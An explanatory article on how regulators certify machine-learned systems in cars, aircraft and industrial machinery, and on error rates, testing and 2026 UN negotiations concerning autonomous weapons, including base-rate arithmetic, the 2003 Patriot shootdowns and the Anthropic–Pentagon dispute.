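UL 4600, an American standard now in its third edition (2023), is built around the safety case. It lists many hazards and pitfalls that the safety case must address, and requires an independent assessor to examine the case, but it doesn't prescribe a technology or a failure rate. Developers must also choose measurements that would show, once the system is in service, if one of their assumptions were wrong.

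### Approval rules for automated cars

| Rules | Approval before use | Benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UN Regulation 157 (automated lane keeping) | Yes | Formulas for particular manoeuvres |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 (fully automated vehicles) | Yes | 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, as an indication |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Yes | A careful and competent human driver |
| US federal law | No | None for driving ability |

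UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, is the most specific of these standards. Its original text says when an automated car must avoid hitting another car that cuts in ahead. If the automated car is closing at v metres per second, it must avoid a collision whenever the time to impact is more than v/12 + 0.35 seconds. This allows 0.35 seconds to react and then braking at 6 metres per second squared. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. An engineer could prove that a small neural network that controls the brakes meets this rule, as long as another system measures the gap correctly.

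Nobody can write such a formula for every situation in a city, so a broader draft UN regulation on automated driving relies on a safety case, tests, reports on vehicles in service and an audit of the company's safety management. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to its parent body for a vote in June.

The EU's figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is about a third of the rate for US drivers in early 2026, if they average 30 miles per hour. To support that figure with driving data alone, a company would need 30 million hours without a death, or 900 million miles at that speed. Waymo has driven 271 million miles. As adopted in 2022, the regulation allowed only 1,500 vehicles of each type a year, and 1,500 taxis driving ten hours a day would need five and a half years to drive 30 million hours. EU authorities therefore have to judge a new vehicle mainly by audits, simulation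 and track tests, although the target is a measured rate.

British law requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, which is a stricter standard than being as safe as the average driver. The standard is hard to quantify because nobody has crash statistics for such drivers alone. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

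In the United States, manufacturers themselves certify that their cars meet federal standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes and airbags. NHTSA collects crash reports and can demand a recall if it finds a safety defect. Some states, including California, also require their own permits.

### Industrial machines and the EU AI Act

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010 and recommends development techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL). Its only entry on artificial intelligence, for fault correction, is rated "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. An annex gives a statistical method for software with a service record. For a function in continuous use at SIL 4, this method requires 300 million failure-free hours for 95% confidence. That figure comes from applying the rule of three to the highest failure rate in the SIL 4 range.

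ISO and IEC addressed trained components in a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024). It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Developers can meet the existing safety standards in full.
- They can't, but they can identify the properties that the component needs and methods to check them.
- They can't do even that.

The braking network with three physical inputs probably belongs in the middle class. An end-to-end controller may well belong in the last, since nobody can specify what it should detect. The report contains no requirements, so a company can't certify a product against it. A specification with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to follow.

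The EU AI Act affects aircraft and cars only indirectly. The Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes the rules for those sectors, and EASA responded for aviation with its 2025 proposal. Changes to the Act postpone these requirements for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave the changes final approval in June.

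As passed in 2024, the EU's AI Act covered machinery directly, and industry pressed lawmakers to remove the overlap with the EU's Machinery Regulation. That regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It is unclear whether this includes a network with frozen weights.

### Process, outcome or argument

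These rules combine three philosophies, which differ in what has to convince the authority.

DO-178C and most of IEC 61508 prescribe a process. Developers can use it before a machine has any service record, and an auditor can check whether they followed it. It has a good record in aviation, where software that breaks its own requirements has very rarely brought down an airliner. But following the process doesn't make a wrong requirement safe. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and 346 people died after a flight-control function repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor. The software did what its requirements specified, but Boeing had underestimated the hazard and assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counteract the problem. Errors in a network's training data can do the same kind of harm as wrong requirements and are harder to notice.

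Passengers and pedestrians care about measured outcomes. A rule requiring fewer deaths than human drivers cause applies equally to every technology, and developers can't satisfy it with paperwork. They also don't have to explain a network that nobody fully understands. But the evidence comes only after people have borne the risk, and an average can hide a specific fault, as it did with the school buses.

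A safety case requires the developer to explain why this system is safe. That suits new technology, for which nobody yet knows the right process, and it exposes assumptions that a checklist might omit. But the developer writes the argument and wants it to succeed. After a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and 14 people died, a public inquiry called its safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

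### A safety case for landing guidance

Suppose the developers of a learned landing-guidance system add a monitor that compares the camera's estimate of the aircraft's position with a satellite receiver's estimate and warns the pilot if the two disagree. The developers want to show that the system gives dangerously wrong guidance without a warning on at most one approach in 100,000.

| Claim | Evidence | Rests on |
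| --- | --- | --- |
| The network is dangerously wrong on at most 1 in 1,000 approaches | 3,000 independent test approaches without a dangerous error | Test |
| The monitor misses at most 1 in 100 of these errors | 300 provoked errors, all caught | Test |
| The network gives the same results on the aircraft's computer | The whole test set, run again there | Test |
| The monitor's code always warns when the two positions differ by more than the limit | A machine-checked proof | Proof |
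| No single fault can corrupt both positions | Separate sensors, power supplies and software | Architecture |
| The test approaches and provoked errors resemble those in service | Expert review | Judgment |
| A pilot who gets a warning can land by eye or go around | Clear weather, trials with pilots, expert opinion | Judgment |

Multiplying the first two numbers gives one in 100,000. Each holds with 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. The proof covers only the monitor's code and doesn't establish that the satellite position is correct.

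The claim that the tests resemble service is the weakest. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure of it and has no idea how the system would perform if it were false. By the conservative reasoning used for test records, the remaining doubt could raise the probability of dangerous guidance by as much as one percentage point, a thousand times the target. To keep the increase below the target, the assessor would have to be more than 99.999% sure, and it's hard to see how expert review could justify that. A developer can reduce the doubt by starting with a few aircraft at a few airports and recording every difference between the camera and satellite readings.

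### Can a process demonstrate a failure rate?

The main objection to certifying networks by process is that nobody can derive a failure rate from a list of completed tasks. A developer can meet every objective in the W-shaped process and still have a network that fails once in 10,000 hours.

Nobody has demonstrated a catastrophic failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour even for conventional software. 300 million hours without a software-caused catastrophe, roughly what a very successful airliner family might collect, would support a rate of only about 10⁻⁸ per hour at 95% confidence. Defenders of learned controllers argue that it would therefore be unfair to demand 10⁻⁹ of networks. Littlewood and Strigini had already objected to this use of their work, and the argument doesn't show that networks deserve the same trust. Authorities trust the process for conventional software partly because of those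 hundreds of millions of hours and partly because reviewers can trace each line of code to a requirement, and trained networks so far have neither that operating record nor that traceability.

EASA asks more of neural networks than of conventional software. It wants performance measurements that let engineers estimate the probability of each relevant type of failure. SAE International and EUROCAE are less clear in their joint standard. They treat a deployed network as software that is either correct or incorrect, but they also equate its safety with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some error.

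The assurance levels now open to networks, C and D, are also those where failure rates could be checked in service. By the rule of three, supporting the level D guideline takes 3,000 failure-free hours, and level C takes 300,000, which a hundred aircraft could fly in a year. Level B takes 30 million hours and level A takes three billion. Authorities could therefore admit networks at levels C and D and compare their failure rates with the guidelines to find out whether learning assurance works there. Success at level C would still be weak evidence for level A, where the guideline is 10,000 times stricter.

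## Error rates, testing and rules for autonomous weapons

None of these civil standards covers weapons. The EU AI Act exempts military systems, and defence ministries decide for themselves whether an attack drone is fit for use. A weapon is also meant to destroy things, so its developers can't count all the harm it does as failure.

### Which errors matter

An autonomous weapon can miss a lawful target, which mainly hurts the side that launched it. It can also attack something it should not, such as a civilian or a friendly unit. International humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Finally, the weapon can fail to abort an attack when the situation changes, for example when a bus full of civilians stops beside a target that was lawful when the weapon selected it.

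Some of these errors are much harder to avoid than others. A network can learn to recognize a tank by its shape. But a surrendering soldier may differ from a fighting one only in having his hands raised, and whether a man with a rifle is a soldier or a farmer may depend on facts that no camera can record.

The law also permits some civilian deaths, as long as the harm a commander expects is not excessive compared with the military advantage. Testers therefore need a specification that separates mistakes from harm the commander accepted. The Pentagon defines an "unintended engagement" as force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage.

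No authority has published a numerical limit on such errors. US policy contains none, and neither does GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems. Weapons rules do set numerical limits for other kinds of failure. The 1996 mine protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which the experts work, allows at most one in 1,000 mines scattered from a distance to still work after 120 days. A US standard for fuzes allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that a fuze arms before the arming sequence starts. Engineers can test mines and fuzes by the thousand in a laboratory, but the rate of wrong attacks depends on what is in front of the weapon.

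### The base-rate problem

Suppose a drone searches an area with 1,000 vehicles, of which ten are lawful targets. Its network recognises 95% of the targets and misclassifies 1% of the other vehicles as targets. On average, the drone would strike 9.5 lawful targets and 9.9 other vehicles (1% of 990). About half of its strikes would be wrong, even though the network classifies about 99% of the vehicles correctly.

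If b is the share of lawful targets, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of strikes that are wrong is

f(1 − b)/(f(1 − b) + db).

The next table keeps the same network and changes only the number of targets.

| Lawful targets among 1,000 vehicles | Correct strikes | Wrong strikes | Share wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 475 | 5 | 1% |
| 100 | 95 | 9 | 9% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 51% |
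| 1 | 0.95 | 10 | 91% |

An accuracy figure for a weapon therefore means little without the base rate, which is the share of lawful targets where the weapon will operate. A manufacturer who tests on equal numbers of tanks and lorries gets the result in the top row, but a drone searching for a few launchers in a region full of civilian traffic operates in conditions closer to the bottom rows.

If ten of 1,000 vehicles are targets, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 1 in 10,300 for only 1 in 100 strikes to be wrong. By the rule of three, showing this at 95% confidence requires testing about 31,000 independent civilian vehicles with no false alarms.

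A 1% false-alarm rate per image would be far worse than a 1% rate per vehicle. If the drone takes ten images of each vehicle, makes independent errors on them, and strikes after a single false alarm, it will attack almost 10% of the civilian vehicles.

A person who checks each proposed target can prevent many wrong strikes. If the reviewer rejects 90% of the false alarms and approves 95% of the real targets, 9.0 correct strikes and one wrong strike remain. But the reviewer has to be able to see what the network missed. People who check a machine that is usually right also tend to start agreeing with it, which psychologists call automation bias.

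### Swarms

If a hundred drones with one warhead each search separate areas like this one, about 51 of the 100 strikes will be wrong. The error rate is the same as for one drone, but a commander can cause about 51 wrong strikes with one order.

Drones that search the same area can compare their results. The table shows which of the 1,000 vehicles they would mark as targets under different rules.

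| Rule | Lawful targets marked | Other vehicles marked | Share wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One drone decides | 9.5 | 9.9 | 51% |
| Any of ten drones can decide, independent errors | 10 | 95 | 90% |
| Two drones must agree, independent errors | 9.0 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Two must agree, and 30% of one drone's false alarms also fool the other | 9.0 | 3.0 | 25% |
| Two must agree, identical errors | 9.5 | 9.9 | 51% |

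As with other kinds of voting, agreement among drones helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Drones from one production run make many of the same errors, although seeing a vehicle from different angles should help somewhat. Putting infrared cameras on some of the drones would probably help more.

Communication between drones can also spread a mistake. If the first of ten drones to mark a vehicle as a target calls in the other nine, a single false alarm can lead all ten to strike it.

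### Testing against an enemy

Developers of driverless cars can assume that most road users want to avoid collisions. But an enemy chooses what an autonomous weapon's sensors detect, so the operational profile in the next battle may be nothing like the one used in testing.

Suppose a network fails to recognise tanks under one kind of netting, and one in 1,000 tanks in the test has it. The measured miss rate is 0.1%. Once the enemy finds out, it will put this netting on every tank, and the miss rate will rise to nearly 100%. The test was statistically sound, but its average no longer applies because the enemy has changed the situations the network faces.

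Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes such a case in his book *Four Battlegrounds*. DARPA engineers trained a system to detect people by having US Marines walk around it for several days. They then asked eight Marines to reach it undetected. The system missed all eight, a kind of error that harms no civilians. Two of the Marines somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree.

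Deception can also lead to attacks on civilians. If an enemy starts to carry ammunition in ordinary vans, the attacker may retrain the network to strike vans, and the network would then classify civilian vans as targets too.

Data from combat are also scarce and go out of date quickly. Wood and Hamilton note in *Winning by the Rules* (2026) that militaries in Ukraine adapt their software and electronic warfare within days. Retraining on current data from the front makes a weapon more useful, but testing one version can take longer than developing the next. If a developer releases new weights every two weeks and each version needs 31,000 clean vehicles, testers must check about 2,200 a day. They could do this by replaying recorded images, but the recordings would show outdated camouflage, and real flights would be much slower.

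Even a record of actual use may be missing. A one-way drone destroys its own memory when it explodes, and jamming can stop it from transmitting anything beforehand. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) argues that nobody can verify what a jammed drone saw or targeted, even after the strike. The available records therefore come mostly from missions without jamming, where a human operator could have helped.

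The rule of three assumes that testers notice every failure. If an army learns of only one in ten of its wrong strikes, 1,000 missions with no known wrong strike support an upper limit of 3% on the rate of wrong strikes, instead of 0.3%. The warring sides will also often disagree about whether the dead were civilians.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented cases involve Patriot, an older US air defence system that detects and classifies aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire automatically while a crew supervises. Programmers wrote its classification rules by hand.

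During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing its crew of two. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The British inquiry found that the criteria for this classification were too broad and that the Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was probably not working. The battery had poor communications with its headquarters, and its crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

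A Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and damaged it. Then, on 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile.

Official investigations confirmed both shootdowns and established their main causes. It is harder to say how much of the failure was due to the machine, because people were supervising in both cases. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software.

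The Patriots also engaged nine Iraqi missiles, so two of their 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. Yet allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the batteries shot down only about one flight in 20,000. The Defense Science Board likewise noted that roughly 60 batteries must have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Because there were so many more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles, even a tiny false alarm rate made a large share of the engagements wrong.

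### Autonomous drones in Ukraine

There is much less evidence about weapons that use trained networks. In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya could attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that they had killed anyone that way.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes what was probably the first case of autonomous drones killing people. In 2024, ten drones attacked a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine and killed at least two soldiers. Drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said AI had identified the targets. He also said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area.

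The claim that no human chose the targets appears to rest on the manufacturer's account. Nobody has published what the drones detected, what they ignored, or how many hit anything. If Kokhanovskyy's description is right, the network hardly had to tell soldiers from civilians, and civilians' safety depended on whether the person who chose the field knew that no civilians were there.

In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Zaporizhzhia region. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. A forensic analysis found that it had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering.

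The deaths and the missing data link are well supported. But the drone's intended target was a set of fuel tanks, so the cause was probably a steering failure rather than the misidentification of people. A perfect test score for target recognition would not have prevented that failure. Testers have to fly the whole closed loop, including take-off, navigation and obstacles. Even if the drone had worked, burning propane could have killed the people.

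Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended these deaths, since the operators had chosen a category of target rather than specific victims. Others argue that existing law covers such cases, because whoever launches a weapon remains responsible for taking precautions. Both sides agree that somebody should have assessed the risk before launch, but they disagree about whether a court could punish anyone for deaths that nobody foresaw.

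We can't calculate an error rate from these cases, because nobody outside the two armies knows how many autonomous attacks there have been, and the armies may not know how many went wrong.

### The Pentagon's directive and its test office

The main US policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised by the Biden administration in January 2023. It requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

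It requires developers to show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask for instructions. After any later change, testers must check that critical safety features still work. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, the weapon must go through testing again.

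Senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some are exempt, such as weapons that defend a base or ship under an operator's supervision, as Patriot does. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the military need is urgent. The directive requires a low probability of unintended engagements but gives no threshold, so each group of reviewers can set its own standard.

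Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered an update in a memorandum of 5 June 2026. The Pentagon had 90 days, but the government had not published the new text by late September, according to 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Chinese summary of news reports.

The Pentagon also has an independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. In December 2024 it issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, which treats testing as continuing throughout a system's life. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut from 94 to 46, arguing that the office duplicated work by the armed services' own testers. The cut left those testers in place, but fewer outsiders now check whether their trials are realistic. It came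 as the Pentagon was trying to buy many more drones.

### Legal reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review every new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol, but Wood and Hamilton note that it has carried out similar reviews as a matter of policy since 1974.

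Lawyers can usually tell whether a rifle is lawful from a description of it, but for a weapon that selects its own targets, they need to know how often it will select the wrong ones. A weapon that nobody can direct at a lawful target is illegal everywhere. One with a 1% false alarm rate may be lawful against ships on the open sea and unlawful in a town. A useful legal review therefore has to state an operating domain, and its conclusion can be no more reliable than the test results it uses.

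Article 36 does not specify how states should review the legality of new weapons or how much evidence a review needs, and it does not require states to publish their reviews. Only a minority of states are known to conduct these reviews systematically. One country's lawyers could approve a weapon that another's would reject, and outsiders would probably never see the reasons.

The UN draft says that states should review any change that significantly affects how the weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets. Retraining complicates this review too, because it takes tests to find out whether a change to a trained network has such an effect.

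Wood and Hamilton distinguish the US legal review, the review under Directive 3000.09, and testing, though all three draw on much the same evidence. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside weapons companies so that review runs alongside development, because a defect found at the end forces the company to redo every version built on it. This could save months, but the advisers would give input only if the company wanted it. They also couldn't reduce the number of trials needed to demonstrate a given error rate.

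### The UN negotiations of 2026

The experts' draft of December 2025 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. A weapon still counts if a person has set the target's parameters, so the definition would cover a drone set to look for fuel tanks.

The draft prohibits using such a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. Among other things, it says that states should:

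- restrict the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements,
- keep the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including through machine learning during use,
- make sure that they can deactivate it in time, or that it destroys or disables itself,
- test it, including in realistic simulations.

A July 2026 version added that the weapon's functions should be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to keep this clause.

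The clause was changed on the last day of the September session. According to Prokerala's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), a news agency story based on reporting by The Washington Post, US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours that day revising the text. They removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", a requirement to consider ethics, and a requirement that people review targets identified by AI before an attack. The talks were held behind closed doors, and each delegation had about ten legal experts.

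The 128 countries then agreed on the text, as Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still described the text as a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations.

"Predictable" and "reliable" were not defined numerically, so removing them did not abolish any measurable limit. But a later treaty could have set numerical limits for them, as the mines protocol did for self-destruction, and their removal leaves less wording to which such limits could be added.

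In November, the convention's Review Conference met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. At about two in the morning on the last night, the proposal still read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

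The experts now have until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", but the Red Cross regretted it.

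The convention works by consensus, so any single state can block a binding text in 2028 as well. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the convention, as states did to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, though the countries with the most advanced weapons might not take part.

### The case that machines would err less than soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since the 2000s that autonomous weapons could eventually follow the laws of war better than people do. A robot feels no fear or anger and doesn't have to shoot first to protect itself, so it can wait for more certainty before firing. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey in which about one in ten soldiers and marines in Iraq said they had mistreated civilians or needlessly damaged their property.

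The US government made a related argument to the UN experts in 2018, saying that more accurate and better-informed weapons could reduce civilian casualties. Human errors are serious. In August 2021, American drone crews and analysts followed a car in Kabul for about eight hours before a strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

Nobody has shown that autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes than soldiers. If they did, a ban would lead to more deaths, and to that extent the argument is sound. Waymo could compare its cars' record with police statistics on millions of human crashes, but no comparable statistics exist for soldiers, because armies don't record every decision not to shoot.

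Testers could compare soldiers with the network directly, on a small scale, by showing both the same recordings in random order and counting each side's wrong decisions. If soldiers wrongly chose to fire in one case in 100, it would take about 300 cases without an error to show that the network does no worse. This would not test judgment under fire, where Arkin expects the machine's biggest advantage, or performance against an enemy trying to fool a particular network.

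Civilian deaths can also rise even as the error rate per strike falls. If autonomy halves the share of mistaken strikes but makes attacks so cheap that their number triples, the number of mistaken strikes rises by 50%.

### The Red Cross and unpredictable weapons

The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects the user can't sufficiently predict, a separate ban on those that target people, and limits on the rest. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon that targets people would not pose a significant risk of violations, partly because soldiers may be wounded or surrendering.

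It also calls for restricting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops, but if the weapon strikes an hour later, the bus may be taking people to work. A tank's status doesn't change in this way, and its shape is easier to recognise. Earlier drafts of the UN text contained such a restriction, but the July draft did not.

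The proposal to ban unpredictable weapons is harder to apply, because a weapon can be predictable on average but not in each case. Artillery crews know how widely their shells scatter, but not where the next one will land. A network with a well-measured 1% false alarm rate seems predictable in the same way, but a shell's errors stay close to the aiming point, while a wandering drone's errors can occur anywhere in its search area. A network may also make all its errors on one kind of object, such as a particular make of bus.

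Whether a learned weapon is predictable enough depends on how tightly the user confines it and on whether the measured error rate still applies. A strict reading of the Red Cross position would exclude most networks that search for targets over wide areas, but would probably allow systems that shoot at incoming missiles over an empty sea.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the question of reliability led to a public dispute between the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted contracts that permit every lawful use.

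In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He accepted that such weapons may one day be critical for national defence. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not taken up the offer.

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, wrote that the department didn't want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes" and would not let a company dictate how it makes operational decisions. The following day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth moved to label the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. According to Crowell & Moring, the June memorandum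 then ordered an end to contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

Amodei said that the models are too unreliable for this task today, and Parnell did not claim that they are reliable enough. They disagreed about who should decide. The Pentagon holds that elected officials and the law should set the limits on military force, and that a private company has no mandate to do so. Anthropic holds that a supplier shouldn't knowingly sell a product for a use in which it is likely to fail.

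Neither side gave an error rate or a threshold, so outsiders can't check whether the models are reliable enough. Whether they are would also depend on the task. A frontier language model is far too large to run on a small drone, and would more likely pick targets from reports and images at a command post. Test results for the small networks that steer drones are therefore weak evidence about language models, and vice versa.

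### What a test standard could contain

No state has adopted a public test standard for autonomous weapons, but the UN drafts, the Pentagon's directive and outside experts' proposals share several elements.

Limits on area and time are the most useful of these because they let the commander influence the base rate. Suppose reconnaissance shows that a field holds ten tanks and ten other vehicles. The network with 95% detection and 1% false alarms would then make 9.5 correct strikes and 0.1 wrong ones, compared with 9.9 wrong ones in the wider area. A short mission also leaves less time for the situation to change. If civilians pass a target every half hour on average, the chance that some arrive within ten minutes of the last human check is 28%, but within one minute it is only 3%. Tests can show that the weapon stays inside its limits, but not that the reconnaissance was right.

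Error limits should apply separately to each type of object. Suppose a test includes 10,000 civilian vehicles, 50 of them ambulances, and the weapon attacks ten of the ambulances and nothing else. Its overall false alarm rate is only 0.1%, but it attacks one ambulance in five. To show that it attacks at most one ambulance in 1,000, the testers need about 3,000 independent encounters with ambulances in which it never attacks. Showing the same for surrendering soldiers would take as many encounters, with actors playing the soldiers.

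In adversarial trials, a separate team tries to fool the weapon with camouflage, decoys, jamming and any other method it can think of. The team should be able to experiment on the weapon itself, since an enemy will eventually capture one. If the team finds a trick within a day, the developers know that the enemy will too. A month of failed attempts shows that the weapon is hard to fool, but it doesn't give a probability of failure in battle.

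Testers would have to repeat at least part of the trials after every update. Replaying old recordings can quickly reveal whether the new weights have brought back an old mistake, but it misses new mistakes that arise in situations the recordings don't contain or only in the closed loop. A state could require a full retest for each change to the targeting network and allow quicker checks for other changes, such as a new radio.

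Recorded data would let an army measure errors in service. A drone could send a compressed image of its target and the network's score just before impact, or a second drone could film the strike. Jamming may block the transmission, and filming requires an extra drone. Recording only some missions still helps if the army picks them at random in advance, because the recorded missions are then representative of the rest. In the weapon's safety case, the army could specify the error rate at which it would ground the fleet.

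Abort functions are the easiest part to test. If a drone obeys 300 abort commands out of 300, the chance that it ignores one is below 1%, at 95% confidence, in conditions like those of the test. Attack drones also have an advantage over cars and airliners, since they can usually give up the attack and come down somewhere empty. (A system that defends a ship against missiles has no such option, because doing nothing may sink the ship.)

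An abort command can't reach a jammed drone. Designers could make the drone abort whenever it loses contact, which would protect civilians who arrive late. But an enemy could then stop every attack by jamming, and armies want autonomous drones largely because jamming stops remotely controlled ones. A possible compromise is a timer that lets the drone attack for, say, two minutes after it loses contact and then makes it abort. Testers can check the timer thoroughly, but somebody still has to decide how many minutes are acceptable, which depends on how quickly civilians could arrive.
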